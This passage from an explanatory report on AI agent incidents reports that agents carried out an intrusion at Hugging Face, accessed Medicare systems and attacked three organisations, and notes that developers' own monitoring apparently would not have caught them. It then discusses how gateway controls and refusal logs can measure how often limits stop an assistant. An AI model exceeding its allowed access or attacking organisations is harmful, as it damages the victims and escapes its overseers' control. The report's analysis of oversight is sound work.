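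Much of what is known also depends on Hugging Face having noticed an intrusion. That discovery led OpenAI to review its records and find the Medicare access. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to begin the review that found its models' attacks on three organisations. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would have caught those incidents. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the evidence of the other incidents might have gone unread for much longer.

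The known cases can't be used to calculate how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many incidents went undiscovered or how many times a control worked. If a gateway blocks an agent's attempt to submit a form, for example, the website's operator never learns of it and no newspaper reports it.

Judgements about which control would have prevented each incident have the same weakness as IBM's 92% figure. Investigators can nearly always find a missing control after a failure, but they rarely examine organisations that lacked the same control and had no incident. An insurer can do slightly better with its own systems, because its gateway logs refused calls as well as successful ones. It can count how often each limit stopped the assistant and check a sample of the refused calls to see how many would have caused harm.
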